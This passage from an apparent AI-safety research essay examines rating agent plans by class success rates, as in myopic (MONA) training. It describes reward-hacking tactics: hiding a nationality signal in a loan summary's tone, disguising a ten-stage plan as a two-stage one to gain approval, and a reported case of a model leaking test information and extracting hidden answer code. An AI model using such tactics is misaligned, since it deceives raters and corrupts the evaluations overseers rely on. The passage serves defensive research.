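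A class success rate reveals much less about a particular action than letting a model finish the task does. In the loan task, every change in the wording of a summary could affect the frozen model's decision, so training could search for wordings that made the decision more accurate. If the rater instead looks up the success rate for loan summaries in general, an honest summary and one with a hidden signal get the same figure:

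| Source of the approval | Honest summary | Summary that hides nationality in its tone |
|---|---|---|
| A model finishes the task | at most 0.4 | up to 1.0 |
| Record of honest loan decisions | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The agent can gain up to 0.6 by hiding the nationality if a model finishes the task, but it gains nothing if the approval comes from the record. With eight classes of plan, the record can supply only eight different figures, however many actions the agent tries. The rates also come from other agents' past plans, so the agent can't change them during training.

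This protection depends on keeping the classes broad. Farquhar and colleagues warn against approval that developers work out backwards from outcomes, and a record with very narrow classes would have the same effect. If one class were "summaries that describe a low income as stable", its success rate might show which wording gets loans approved. Narrower classes give the agent more to exploit, although forecasters usually prefer them because the past cases are more like the new one.

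Broad classes are also limited because they can correct a rater who overvalues long plans in general, but can't help the rater choose between two ten-stage plans. The rater still has only their own forecast for that choice, and in the experiment with maths questions, people's preferences between two plans were barely better than chance.

A first test could use the loan task. Researchers would give the scoring model success rates for a few broad classes of summary, train the agent on the model's approval, and then change the nationality on the applications. If the decisions changed too, hacking would have returned despite the broad classes.

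### Plans that look like a better class

An agent could gain approval by making its step look like part of a class with a high success rate. For instance, it might describe the ten-stage plan as two large stages. A rater who applied the 81 per cent success rate for two-stage plans would value it at 81, more than twice its true value of 34.9.

MONA doesn't prevent an agent from merging the stages of a plan, because the agent can do this in a single step. Lindner told Filan that the first steps of a hack will usually look strange to a person and so earn less approval than an ordinary plan. A plan with merged stages wouldn't look strange, so a rater might have no reason to give it less approval.

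It would help if someone other than the agent sorted the plans, using features that are hard to disguise and without knowing the success rates. For example, they could count the outside services a plan relies on instead of the stages the agent lists. Developers could also compare the plan with what the agent later does, and use what they learn to improve the sorting rules before the next training run. If they instead lowered the approval for the original step, that approval would again depend on later events.

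### Records from a weaker agent

A rater who relies on old records may underestimate a more capable agent. Suppose a new agent succeeds at 97 per cent of stages instead of 90. A is then worth 47.0 and B 73.7, but a rater using the old record will still choose A. That rater loses 26.7 points, nearly five times what the optimistic rater lost by choosing B with the old agent.

Flyvbjerg could use data from decades-old railways because he found no sign that cost forecasts had improved. AI agents improve much faster, and an agent also improves during training, so even a record of its own earlier work may be out of date by the time training ends.

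Developers could update the record with the agent's latest results, but this would bring back some of the incentive that MONA removes. If the agent found a hack that raised the apparent success rate of ten-stage plans from 35 to 60 per cent, raters using the new record would prefer B to A. The next round of training would then encourage more ten-stage plans, including those that allow the hack. This effect would be slower and less precise than in ordinary training, because every ten-stage plan would get the same increase.

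Human raters may update their expectations anyway. Someone who watches an agent finish hundreds of tasks will form an impression of which plans work, and will count any hacks they failed to notice as successes. To prevent this, developers could keep raters from seeing how the plans they rate turn out.

### Successes that were cheats

A record can also be wrong from the start because some of the past successes were reward hacks. METR (2026) reported such a case in June after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR wanted to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. But it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

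METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task doesn't allow, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would score its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR's estimate depended heavily on how it counted these attempts. An invented record of 100 plans, with 30 honest successes, 40 cheats and 30 failures, shows how the same choice would affect a success rate:

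| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval | Success rate in the invented record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 30% |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 50% |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given | 70% |

METR doesn't consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The highest figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and METR believed from other evidence that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing models.

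Counting detected cheats as failures seems the best choice for a record that raters will use, because they need to know how often such plans succeed honestly. But undetected cheats would still inflate the success rate. If checkers caught 32 of the 40 cheats in the invented record, the other 8 would count as successes, and the rate would be 38 per cent instead of 30.

The error would be larger for kinds of plan where cheating is common and hard to detect. Raters who trusted the record would give those plans too much approval, and the new agent would learn to choose them. The old agent's hacks could therefore influence the new agent's training, even though nobody had based the new agent's approval on the results of its own actions.
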